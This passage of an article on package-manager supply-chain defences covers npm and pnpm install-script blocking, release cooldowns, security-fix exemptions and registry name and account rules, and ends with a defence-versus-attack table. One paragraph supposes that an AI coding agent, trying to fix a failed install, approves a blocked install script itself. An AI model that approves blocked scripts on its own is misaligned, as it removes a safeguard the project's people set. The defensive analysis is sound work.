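| Dependency at a Git or outside web address | Refuses it | Refuses it only if it is transitive |
| Minimum age of a release | None | One day, with an exception described below |
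| Lockfile | Writes one | Writes one and checks its entries against the age rule |

Both programs stop if a downloaded file doesn't match the hash in the lockfile, but pnpm has done so consistently only since version 11.4. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.4* that an ordinary `pnpm install` used to log the mismatch, query the registry again and overwrite the recorded hash. If an attacker had replaced the file on the registry, pnpm could have recorded the replacement's hash as the correct one.

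npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, but a team has to turn it on. Optional settings can also fail silently. Before version 12, a pnpm user who misspelt `minimumReleaseAge` got neither the chosen wait nor a warning. pnpm 12 reports the unknown setting and suggests the right name.

Python's tools also leave it to users to turn on a waiting period for new releases. According to Willison, uv has accepted a relative period, such as seven days, since December 2025. pip could at first only ignore files uploaded after a fixed date, which somebody had to keep changing. It gained relative periods in April 2026, a month after the LiteLLM attack.

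### What blocking install scripts prevents

Blocking install scripts removes the attacker's quickest way to run code. It would have stopped the axios malware, which ran as soon as npm installed the extra package. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* estimates that blocking install scripts would have avoided most of the major attacks of 2025, including two Shai-Hulud waves. Semgrep sells security tools, but this advice is free to follow.

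npm 12 also closes some less obvious routes. Some packages contain parts written in languages such as C++, and npm used to compile these automatically even if the package listed no install script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers had already moved to this route. Git dependencies were a problem too. GitHub explains that a settings file inside one could replace the Git program itself, and so run code even for a user who had turned scripts off.

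With its default settings, npm 12 would have refused the outside dependencies that the TanStack and PhantomRaven attackers used.

*npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* points out that the change doesn't make packages trustworthy, and malware can still run when the application loads the package. The chalk and debug malware ran in web browsers, and insanitybit's *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) notes that the malware in web3.js, a cryptocurrency package, also ran only when a program used the package.

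With an agent, the delay may be only seconds, because agents often run the program or its tests right after installing. `npx`, the command used in the `react-codeshift` case, leaves no delay. Blocking scripts probably still reduces the damage, since a project may install many packages that it never loads on a developer's machine.

Some legitimate packages don't work without their install scripts. npm skips unapproved scripts and finishes the installation, so the program may fail later for no obvious reason. An agent trying to fix that failure could itself approve the script, and npm has an option that approves all pending scripts at once. npm records the approvals in the manifest, where a reviewer can see them.

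npm ties each approval to one version by default. If an attacker later hijacks the package, the new version's script stays blocked until somebody approves it. pnpm's approvals cover later versions too, and its documentation advises caution when updating a package that has one.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A cooldown blocks any package version that has been public for less than a set time, so that others can find any malware first. William Woodruff, who co-wrote PyPI's attestation standard, made the best-known case for it in November 2025. In Willison's (2025) summary, people usually notice a hijacked package within hours, so those who install updates on release day face most of the danger.

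Woodruff counted ten past attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week, as *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts. A seven-day wait would have blocked those eight. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and insanitybit calls the whole method "basically just not a very good idea". But the attacks described in earlier sections divide in a similar way:

| Attack | How long it lasted | Would a seven-day wait have blocked it? |
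|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | First warning after half an hour, removal within hours | Yes |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Yes |
| axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Reused Shai-Hulud file, 2026 | About 4.5 hours | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No |
| event-stream, 2018 | About 7 weeks | No |
| `function-flag` (MALFEX), found in 2026 | Over 2 years | No |

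A one-day wait would have given the same result in every row, because each attack lasted either a few hours or more than a month. Even the short attacks lasted longer than the hour within which, according to pnpm's documentation, people usually find and remove malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* recommends waiting a week, or at least a day, and the extra days allow more time for slower detection.

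No practical wait would have stopped the other three. Waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. greg.heffner.live's *Patch fast let it bake* calls xz the attack that a cooldown does not solve, and the same limit applies to `function-flag`.

pnpm's default wait also has an exception that matters for AI tools. If every version that fits the request is too new, pnpm installs a new one anyway. An ordinary update is safe from this, because pnpm can fall back on last week's release. But a package that an attacker registered this morning has no older release, so by the documented rule pnpm would install it. The same applies if an agent requests an exact version an hour after its publication.

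A team can close this gap by setting the one-day wait explicitly in its own settings, even though one day is already the default. pnpm then treats the rule as strict and blocks the installation. By default, it still skips the check if the registry doesn't record publication dates, which is the case for some private mirrors.

Age checks can also fail if someone changes the code behind an old version. An article also called *Dependency cooldowns* distinguishes the attack on Trivy, the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's credentials, from the axios and LiteLLM releases. The Trivy attackers hijacked existing version labels, which would have passed an age check.

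In July 2026, PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement that the security company Aviatrix cites. A Python release can consist of several files, so before this change an attacker with a stolen account could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years.

### When the new release is a security fix

A cooldown delays good releases as well as bad ones. In the Equifax case, somebody exploited the Struts flaw three days after the fix came out. A strict seven-day wait would have held the fix back for another four days. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose one-day wait blocked an urgent fix until the team exempted the package.

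Tools differ in how they exempt security fixes from the waiting period. GitHub's Dependabot opens pull requests that update a project's packages. Since July, it has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, but GitHub says it still opens security updates immediately. Kochan writes in *pnpm 11.0* that pnpm's `audit --fix` command automatically adds the fixed versions to the list of exceptions. npm users have to add exceptions themselves. If the waiting period blocks a fix, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and reports a failure.

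An npm exemption from the waiting period covers every version of the package, so it would also let in a hijacked release unless somebody remembers to remove the exemption. pnpm can exempt a single version. Its automatic exemptions follow published security advisories, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by describing a release as urgent, but a fix published without an advisory has to wait like any other release.

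Routine updates cause trouble too. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project where pnpm's age rule made automated builds fail on Dependabot's pull requests. The project depended indirectly on `caniuse-lite`, which publishes a new version almost every day. A team that sees these failures often enough may turn the rule off.

Waiting to install new releases is mostly an inconvenience for a project that scans for known flaws and exempts their fixes from the delay. Without exemptions, it is less clear whether waiting makes the project safer, because a known flaw can be as dangerous as a hijacked release.

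### What if everybody waited?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns depend on other people installing the malware first and acting as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited seven days, the malware might go unnoticed during that time and start harming people on the eighth day instead.

Some cases support this objection. A victim found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a computer, and a user found the xz backdoor because logins were slow. But the security company StepSecurity found the TanStack attack, and another security company, Aikido, warned chalk's maintainer. Companies like these examine new releases continuously, whether or not their customers install them.

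The LiteLLM figures give a rough idea of the worst case, in which only victims can find malware. The first report came 79 minutes after the upload. People downloaded the malicious versions about 119,000 times in 152 minutes, so at a steady rate some 62,000 downloads came before that report. Suppose that it always takes this many downloads for somebody to notice. If most installations wait, the first report comes later:

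- with 90% waiting, after 79 × 10 = 790 minutes, or about 13 hours
- with 99% waiting, after 79 × 100 = 7,900 minutes, or about five and a half days
- with 99.9% waiting, after about 55 days

A one-day cooldown would still work in the first case, and a seven-day cooldown would work in the first two. So if nearly everyone uses cooldowns, longer ones will be safer, unless scanners find most of the malware. Scanners already find a good deal of it, so the real delays should be shorter than these.

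Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first eight days, which would give early users little to notice. OpenSourceMalware expects npm's own scan to miss code that waits or needs a particular trigger, because five minutes is too short to run a package and watch how it behaves. But the hidden code is still in the package during the cooldown, and other scanners can spend days examining it.

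The essay's alternative is an upload queue at the registry, which would hold each release before anyone could install it. Every user would get the same protection without configuring anything, whereas cooldowns need separate work from each of Python's many package managers and from every project. npm's scan already acts as a short queue, normally delaying releases by about five minutes, and by 15 or more at busy times. A queue of several days would allow much better scanning, but the registry would have to decide which security fixes could skip it.

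Seth Larson, who coined "slopsquatting", wants every package manager to accept one global setting for how long to wait before installing a new release, such as seven days. *Package managers need to cool down* describes the aim as bringing the response to automated attacks "back into the realm of human intervention". Until registries hold releases for longer, a global setting is probably the most useful change, because it would also cover projects that an agent creates from scratch.

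### Names, accounts and quarantine

Registries can block some packages by name before anyone installs them. PyPI ignores capitalisation and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character, so nobody can register `Azure_Core` alongside `azure-core`. npm rejects a new name that matches an existing one once punctuation is removed, and only the organisation that owns a prefix can publish under it.

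These rules compare spelling, so they can't catch a plausible name that means something new. npm accepted `react-codeshift` from a researcher and `plain-crypto-js` from the axios attackers. The rules also let outsiders register most of the npm names that all five models in Churilov's study invented. A registry could reserve such names, as ClawHub has considered doing for skills. The list of shared names is short enough that this would take little work, but somebody would have to update it for each new generation of models.

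Registries can also slow down an account thief. According to GitHub, since June 2026 npm has made a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or a login with a recovery code. The axios attacker changed the account's email address before publishing, so the new rule would probably have blocked the release for three days and given the maintainer time to recover the account. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid that trigger by leaving the email address unchanged.

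PyPI's automatic quarantine makes a package unavailable only after trusted reporters have flagged it, so it can't protect the first users, as the `telnyx` case showed. npm can now hold a suspicious release before publication, which can protect the first users too if the scanner detects the danger.

### Which defence stops which attack

The table below assumes a team applies each defence strictly. "Scanners" covers malware scanners and databases of known flaws. The provenance check requires the expected repository and workflow. In the last column, the team installs only exact versions it has approved.

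| Attack | Scanners | Provenance check | Seven-day cooldown | Blocked install scripts | Approved versions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Partly: they recognise familiar malware | No: the team has no expected source for the name | Partly: an attacker can register the name early and wait | Partly: malware can run at first use | Yes: nobody has approved the name |
| Typosquat | Partly: new malware may match no known pattern | No: the team's rule covers only the correct name | Partly: some fakes stay up for months | Partly: ordinary code still runs | Yes: the list has only the correct spelling |
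| Account takeover | Partly: detection can take hours | Often: the thief's upload lacks the project's usual provenance | Usually: most such releases disappear within hours | Partly: this would have stopped axios but not chalk | Yes: the new version is not on the list |
| Build hijack | Partly: the warning may come after release | No: the real workflow signs the malware | Usually: the TanStack releases lasted only hours | Partly: an attacker can alter ordinary code instead | Yes: the new version is not on the list |
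| Hostile maintainer | Partly: a patient author can disguise the code | No: the maintainer controls the source and the build | Rarely: xz and event-stream went unnoticed for weeks | Rarely: the event-stream malware ran inside the finished app | Partly: a reviewer may approve a disguised release |
| Vulnerable version | Yes, for known flaws: databases list them | No: the flaw comes from the real project | No: old releases pass and fixes may have to wait | No: the flaw is in ordinary code | Partly: researchers may find the flaw after approval |
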